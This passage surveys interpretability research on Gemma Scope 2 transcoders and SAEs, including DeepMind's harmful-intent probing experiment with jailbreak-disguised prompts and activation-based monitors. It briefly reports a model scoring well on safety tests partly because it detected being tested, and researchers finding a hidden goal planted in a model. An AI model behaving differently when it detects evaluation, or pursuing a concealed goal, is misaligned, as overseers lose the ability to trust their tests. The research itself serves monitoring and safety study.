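McDougall and colleagues compared graphs from CLTs and single-layer transcoders and generally found, as Anthropic had, that CLTs gave graphs with fewer nodes and edges. For both kinds of transcoder, adding skip connections also reduced the number of nodes needed to account for a given share of the influence. The published node comparison covers only one prompt, "The National Data Authority (N", on Gemma 3 1B IT, so it can't show how large the advantage usually is.

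Ameisen and colleagues explain the saving with a prompt about capital cities. Single-layer transcoders gave a chain of seven "Copenhagen" latents, each activating the next. The CLT replaced the chain with latents at layer 1 that wrote to all the later layers. This is much easier to read, and there is less risk of losing track of the computation because one latent is missing.

But the model may actually compute the answer in several steps. In the single-layer graph, "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" latents reinforced each other, and the CLT graph did not show this. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, another ICML 2026 paper, demonstrates the problem in a toy model whose true circuit is known. The CLT turned a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step computations that produced the same behaviour. A low node count is therefore weak evidence that a graph is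 correct.

### Latents that copy single neurons

Researchers use transcoders because individual neurons seem to respond to too many unrelated things. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, question whether this is reason enough. They studied 13 openly available transcoders, six of them from Gemma Scope 2, and found that many latents closely match a single neuron. Shabalin also co-wrote the 2025 paper that favoured transcoders over SAEs.

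Shabalin and Piotrowski call a latent a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder directions both match those of the same neuron. The cosine similarity must exceed 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the test. A value of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. Gemma 3's neurons can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others, so the researchers treat each neuron as two units.

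The table gives their results for the 262k transcoders with an L0 of 41 to 47 on the pretrained models. "Share of activations" counts every time any latent is active, so latents that activate often count for more.

| Model | Share of dictionary, one layer two-thirds through (match above 0.6) | Share of activations, same layer | Share of dictionary, average of later half (match above 0.7) | Share of activations, later half |
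|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 3.6% | 48% |
| 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 7.2% | 53% |
| 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 10.7% | 43% |
| 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 17.7% | 55% |

Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but are active more than ten times as often as other latents, on average. Their share of the dictionary grows with model size on both measures, partly because larger models have more neurons while the dictionary stays the same width. Their share of activations rises steadily with model size only at the single layer with the looser cutoff. With the stricter cutoff, that share is about half at every size. In the earlier half of the models, it is 12% to 27%.

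Neuron features also appear often in attribution graphs. In moderately pruned graphs, they made up 45% of the latents in the last third of the layers for the 1B model and 72% for the 27B model.

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether the other latents capture something real that neurons miss, in which case copying neurons might be harmless. They compared how the outputs of the MLP and the transcoder change when the input changes slightly. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Neuron features alone matched the MLP just as well, while all the other latents together reached only about 0.05. This is the strongest evidence against the released transcoders, because the test used them directly. However, the calculation has no term for a skip connection, and including one could improve the match.

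The evidence from random seeds is more mixed. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their own transcoders for that layer in pairs that differed only in their random starting weights. With TopK and 262k latents, about 20,400 latents reappeared in the second run, and 12,600 of those were neuron features. Most of the other latents depended on the starting weights. Many of the latents that weren't neuron features had also stayed close to their random starting directions, so a latent that hardly moves in training isn't necessarily a good one.

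However, Gemma Scope 2 uses JumpReLU, and the JumpReLU version gave a different result. About 67,000 latents reappeared, but only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 were stable without matching a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what these latents represent. Most active latents also moved well away from their starting directions. The paper's claim that only neuron features are stable doesn't hold for this design. Researchers could use the suite's repeat runs to test the released transcoders directly.

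### Prediction, reconstruction and rare concepts

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried using the MLP's own neurons as a sparse substitute for it. They kept only the few dozen most active neurons on each token and trained a linear map to correct the output. On Gemma 3 4B, this preserved the model's next-token probabilities better than the transcoders did but reconstructed the MLP's output much less accurately. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on the model's behaviour.

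The comparison favours the neurons in one respect, because the linear map was trained partly to match the model's predictions, whereas standard transcoder training rewards only reconstruction. Without the map, the neurons did badly on both measures. A fairer test would give the transcoders the same extra training.

Transcoder latents detected specific concepts much better than neurons did. The researchers took 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security", and searched the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B for the single latent or neuron that best detected each one. The text that activated it most strongly contained the phrase for 75.6% of the chosen latents and none of the chosen neurons. In another case, the model represented "red" with three neurons that each had several meanings, while the transcoder had latents specifically for red.

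On 113 broader classification tasks, the best single neuron in Gemma 3 4B beat the best single latent on 70 and lost on 18. But a neuron can do well on such a task just because it responds to something correlated with the answer. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as latents when only the strongest activations were counted, but clearly harder when weaker activations were included.

The Gemma Scope 2 transcoders also gave more complete attribution graphs than neurons did at 10 to 100 active units per token. The replacement score measures completeness as the share of influence that reaches the output from the prompt without passing through an error node. Zhuo and colleagues raised this score from 0.589 with JumpReLU to 0.617 by choosing the most active latents across all layers together. So better training can make the graphs more complete, but the score doesn't show whether the latents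 correspond to anything in the model.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, also supports using neurons as units of analysis. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

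These results may not carry over to Gemma 3. The Qwen model is a mixture of experts, which divides its MLPs into many small parts and uses only a few on each token, so it can have many more neurons. In the two-word phrase test, neurons from a Gemma 4 mixture-of-experts model succeeded on 20.1% of phrases, while neurons from Gemma 3 4B succeeded on none. Specialised neurons may be more common in mixture-of-experts models, in which case a transcoder would add less.

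For circuit tracing in Gemma 3, the neuron findings matter most in the later layers, where it is worth checking whether a latent has a matching neuron. They also affect the choice of width, since Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders with fewer than four times as many latents as the MLP has neurons. The 16k transcoders are below this threshold for every model from 1B up, and at 27B they have fewer latents than the MLP's 21,504 neurons. This counts against Google DeepMind's advice to drop to 16k on the larger models, where the shortfall is greatest.

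## Why the team released the tools after cutting back its research on them

Nine months before it released Gemma Scope 2, the Google DeepMind team announced that it was cutting back its research on SAEs. The March 2025 post that introduced the frequency penalty was mainly about an experiment with disappointing results. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs without learning how well they worked, because nobody has a list of a model's true features to check latents against. Smith and colleagues therefore tested SAEs on a practical task where they could be compared with other methods.

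### Detecting harmful intent

The task was to tell whether a user's prompt to Gemma 2 9B IT had a harmful purpose, even when the prompt contained a successful jailbreak. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each number in an activation. The team expected a probe that used only a few SAE latents to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

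The probes' training set had 4,046 examples, with harmful prompts from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, both public datasets. The team used four jailbreaks to make harmful prompts look innocent. It also made harmless prompts look harmful, such as by asking how many words a dangerous request contained. A second set of 3,850 examples came from different datasets and used two jailbreaks and two ways of making harmless prompts look harmful, none of which were in the training set.

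Linear probes on layer 20 were almost perfect at detecting harmful prompts. The team measured them by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the second set.

A probe on the single best SAE latent couldn't even fit the training data. Probes on several latents could, though the post is inconsistent about how many they needed (about 20 in its summary, five or more in its results). These probes did nearly as well as linear probes on familiar kinds of prompts but distinctly worse on the second set. The team had predicted the opposite. Finetuning the SAEs on chats closed about half the gap.

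Some of the gap came from information the SAEs lost. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation scored only 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on the second set. Chat finetuning only reduced the second drop to 0.039. Smith and colleagues also suggested that harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary wouldn't have helped. They guessed that the gap had several causes.

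The SAEs did help in one way. While looking for latents that separated the two training datasets, the team found that one of the best responded to question marks. Alpaca contained questions but the harmful prompts were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the final tests, and doubted that it would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone. The cleaning presumably helped the linear probes too, so the comparison somewhat understates what the SAEs contributed. But another research group had found similar flaws by looking at the texts that most strongly activated a linear probe.

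### A similar test of the new SAEs

All of this work used first-generation SAEs, which lacked the Matryoshka loss. The closest test of the new SAEs involved detecting topics rather than harmful intent. In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (2026) trained small neural networks to label each token of a response from Gemma 3 1B or 4B with one of seven business topics, such as legal or healthcare. The networks took as input either 1,500 selected SAE latents from the last ten layers or the full activations of those layers.

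The SAEs weren't needed for accuracy. On the 4B model, two of the three network designs did equally well with latents and with raw activations (about 96% and 95% on macro-F1, a standard accuracy score). The third scored 97.5% with raw activations and 95.5% with latents. The networks trained on conversations that another model wrote, but most also worked on Gemma's own responses, with or without SAEs.

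Mallagundla and Patel found that the main benefit of the latents was that the networks reading them could be smaller. These networks had 1.4 to 3.6 million parameters, compared with 7.6 to 20.7 million for networks that read the 4B model's raw activations. But a monitor that uses latents must also compute them, which takes another 3.84 million parameters. With those included, the saving is large for one design (5.9 million against 20.7 million) and modest for the other two. The saving may also come simply from having fewer inputs, since the comparison didn't include raw activations reduced to 1,500 numbers by another method.

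This is consistent with the March 2025 result but doesn't replicate it. Mallagundla and Patel tested the SAE-based networks on altered responses, such as ones with jokes inserted, but didn't test the raw-activation networks on them. Nobody appears to have repeated the harmful-intent test with Gemma Scope 2.

### What the team concluded

The team deprioritised fundamental SAE research, meaning work on understanding and improving the method. It wrote that SAEs and related tools, including transcoders and crosscoders, were "not likely to be a gamechanger any time soon" and might never be. It also speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

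The probing experiment alone wouldn't have been enough to change the team's plans. Other groups had also reported disappointing results for SAEs in probing, in steering and in making models forget dangerous knowledge, while most of the successes were on narrow or contrived tasks. Some results did favor SAEs. For example, researchers at Anthropic had found that they had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology. But Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods.

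The team planned to keep SAEs as one tool among several and was particularly hopeful about using them to investigate puzzling model behaviour. It also thought others should continue SAE research, but focus more on the method's basic limitations and less on small gains in reconstruction.

### Whether the test was fair

A commenter on the post objected that the linear probe was bound to win. The team had started with a human concept and labelled examples of it, and training a probe on those labels finds the direction that best fits them. An SAE is trained without the labels and loses some information. The model might represent harm in a way that is close to the human concept but not identical, and a latent for that representation would score worse on the test while revealing more about the model. The commenter suggested testing whether latents could predict the model's behaviour, such as whether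 it would refuse a request.

This is a good reason not to conclude that the SAEs failed to find the model's own concepts. It weakens the practical conclusion less, because someone who has labelled examples and wants to catch harmful prompts should still use the linear probe. It also doesn't fully explain the result, since fitting the training labels well doesn't guarantee success on new jailbreaks.

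Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, made a related criticism. Marks argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, probes on a few of its latents might not generalise better than ordinary probes. The experiment tested whether classifiers do better when they rely on a few concepts, not whether SAEs find the right concepts. A fairer test would let people read the latents' descriptions and decide which latents the classifier may use.

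A member of the DeepMind team replied that the change of plan was based on many results. The team member said the size of the gap was still evidence against SAEs, because a method that had found the right concepts should at least have come close. The team member added that most of the good applications of SAEs were in discovery, but was unsure whether that justified making them the field's main focus.

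Marks thought that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value came from discovering unexpected problems, and that more would come from cases where nobody can collect the labelled data that a probe needs. For example, a model might give the answer it believes or the answer it thinks the user believes, and it could be very hard to build a dataset that separates the two. Another participant doubted that this would be a problem in practice if researchers put as much effort into the data as they would into interpretability. The harmful-intent experiment can't settle the disagreement, because its labels were easy to get.

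### Discovery and known targets

In December 2025, a few weeks before the release, the team described its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now chose problems relevant to safety, tried the simplest methods first and measured progress on concrete tasks. It thought it had made "significant tactical errors" by judging SAEs on how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations. Nobody knew how much reconstruction error was acceptable, so lowering it was little evidence that SAEs had become more useful.

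The team now described SAEs as powerful for unsupervised discovery, or finding things in a model that nobody had thought to look for. Researchers had used them to find that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and to uncover a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. Researchers using cross-layer transcoders had found a model planning ahead. But the team wrote that once researchers know what they want to study, building a dataset for it works better. It thought the same was probably true of transcoders and crosscoders.

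Its main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time on existing safety tests, partly because it detected that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers weakened this awareness by subtracting a direction from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better than this method.

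The evidence is mixed. The team acknowledged that SAEs seemed to make better detectors of personal data in one study, though not on English text alone. Marks, whose group ran the hidden-goal exercise, noted that a simpler discovery method, searching the model's training data by meaning, had also worked well there.

### The reasons for releasing the suite

McDougall and colleagues begin their technical paper by citing a surge of work that uses SAEs to study how models behave and to trace circuits. They were encouraged by the quality of the research the first Gemma Scope had made possible and wanted to speed up more of it. They also note that a complete set of SAEs costs a lot to train compared with probes or steering.

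The team expected Gemma 3 to behave in more complex ways than Gemma 2, and the new suite covers the larger models and chat versions far better. In announcing the release, the team acknowledged that it had deprioritised fundamental research on such tools, but said it still hoped the community would find them useful.

The team didn't explain further how the release fits with its doubts about SAEs. It had most likely lost confidence that it could make SAEs much better but still thought the existing kind worth using. In the discussion of the March post, one participant said a drawback of SAEs is that they take a lot of resources up front, while other methods work on any model straight away. Users of a public suite don't have to supply those resources, so an SAE can be worth using for them even if it helps only sometimes.

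The paper's list of 22 open problems better shows what the team wanted from the release. McDougall and colleagues write that the list reflects how their views changed over the past year, and that they are less excited about new SAE designs. The largest group, with seven problems, covers practical uses such as understanding why jailbreaks work, explaining hallucinations, and checking whether a model is pursuing a hidden goal.

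Another group of problems involves looking for weaknesses in SAEs. The first is to find practical tasks where SAEs can be compared with simple baselines, as the team had done in March. A third group is about circuits and includes the question of whether Gemma 3 4B adds numbers the way Anthropic found that one of its own models does. The list also still includes basic questions about SAEs, such as how much they miss and how much that matters.

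### What outside researchers have done with it

Researchers used the suite in 2026 mostly to study how models work. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, its fellowship programme and other institutions, is probably the best example. They added a direction for a concept such as "bread" to the activations of Gemma 3 27B at layer 37, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model detected the thought 66.1% of the time for the easier half of the 500 concepts and 8.8% of the time for the rest. With the standard prompt, it never reported a thought when none had been injected.

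They used transcoders to find out how the model did this. Some latents in the layers just after the injection respond to the disturbance. These suppress a second group of latents, called gates, in later layers. When they aren't suppressed, the gates push the model to answer "No". Different concepts activate different early latents, but these act on a common set of gates. The pretrained model doesn't have this circuit, and it claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time whether or not one had been injected.

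Training the model to refuse harmful requests seems to have hidden some of its ability to detect injections. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusal, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Nobody could have trained a probe for the gates in advance, because their existence was unknown. The work also needed transcoders for many layers of a 27B model, which the first Gemma Scope didn't have. Since many late-layer transcoder latents in this model copy single neurons, it would be worth checking whether the gates do too.

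In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside Gemma 3 4B IT when it plays a character. They compared its ordinary replies with its replies as a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog, and with stories it wrote about other characters. From tens of thousands of latents in three layers, they kept 529 that differed between these settings and had a clear effect when turned up or down.

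The roleplay characters shared many latents with the ordinary assistant (30, 44 and 24 at the three layers), while the stories shared very few (1, 7 and 4). Turning up certain latents at layer 9 made the model step out of character and discuss how it would play the part. Danilov and colleagues also found latents for a theatrical, immersed style, and these sometimes became active when an upset user talked to the ordinary assistant. The DeepMind team hoped SAEs would help explain this kind of odd behaviour.

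The exact amount of overlap is less certain. Danilov and colleagues had already discarded latents that were about equally active in every setting, so the assistant and the story characters probably have more in common than the counts suggest. They also used strong steering to make effects easy to see, and the latents may have different effects at normal strength.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) uses SAEs to look for changes that finetuning makes inside a model. Chopra trained four copies of Gemma 3 1B IT on different tasks and compared each with the original. The table gives the cosine similarity before and after training, where 1 means no change in direction. The latents come from the 262k SAEs.

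| Finetuning task | Activations, layer 7 | Latents, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that finetuning changes much more than the activations suggest. That may be right, but both measures can mislead. The very large values that distort FVU can also keep the similarity of activations near 1, which would understate the change. Comparing latents can overstate it, because a tiny change in the activations can push a latent across its threshold. Comparing finetuning with random changes of the same size would help to separate these effects, but Chopra didn't do this.

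Chopra also reports that safety training mainly affects early layers, since it switched 30 latents at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. These counts don't support the claim, because the method lists the ten most affected latents for each unusual direction of change it finds, and it found three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. In the table, safety training changed the latents at layer 22 far more than those at layer 7, as did the other three tasks.

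Others have used the suite to check findings from a different model family. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) first traced how Qwen3 models handle an AI agent's stored notes, then repeated the analysis on Gemma 3 with the 16k transcoders. In both families, the circuits for writing and reading notes were detectable only in larger models. In Gemma 3, they were weak at 1B and much stronger at 4B.

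### Tools for newer models

Alibaba's Qwen team published its own suite, Qwen-Scope, in 2026. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) used Qwen-Scope's residual-stream SAEs for Qwen3 1.7B and 8B to study whether models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers. With both suites, researchers can check whether a result depends on one company's models.

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) reports a reconstruction error of about 14% for the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs and 34% for a Qwen-Scope SAE, even though the Qwen-Scope SAE had four times as many latents. The models and layers differ, so this doesn't show that Google's training was better.

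Neuronpedia lists Decode Research's SAEs for Gemma 4, dated May 2026. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a hackathon project from that spring, trained its own small SAE because Google had not released a Gemma Scope for Gemma 4. In August, Danilov and colleagues still described Gemma 3 4B as one of the most modern models with official SAEs.
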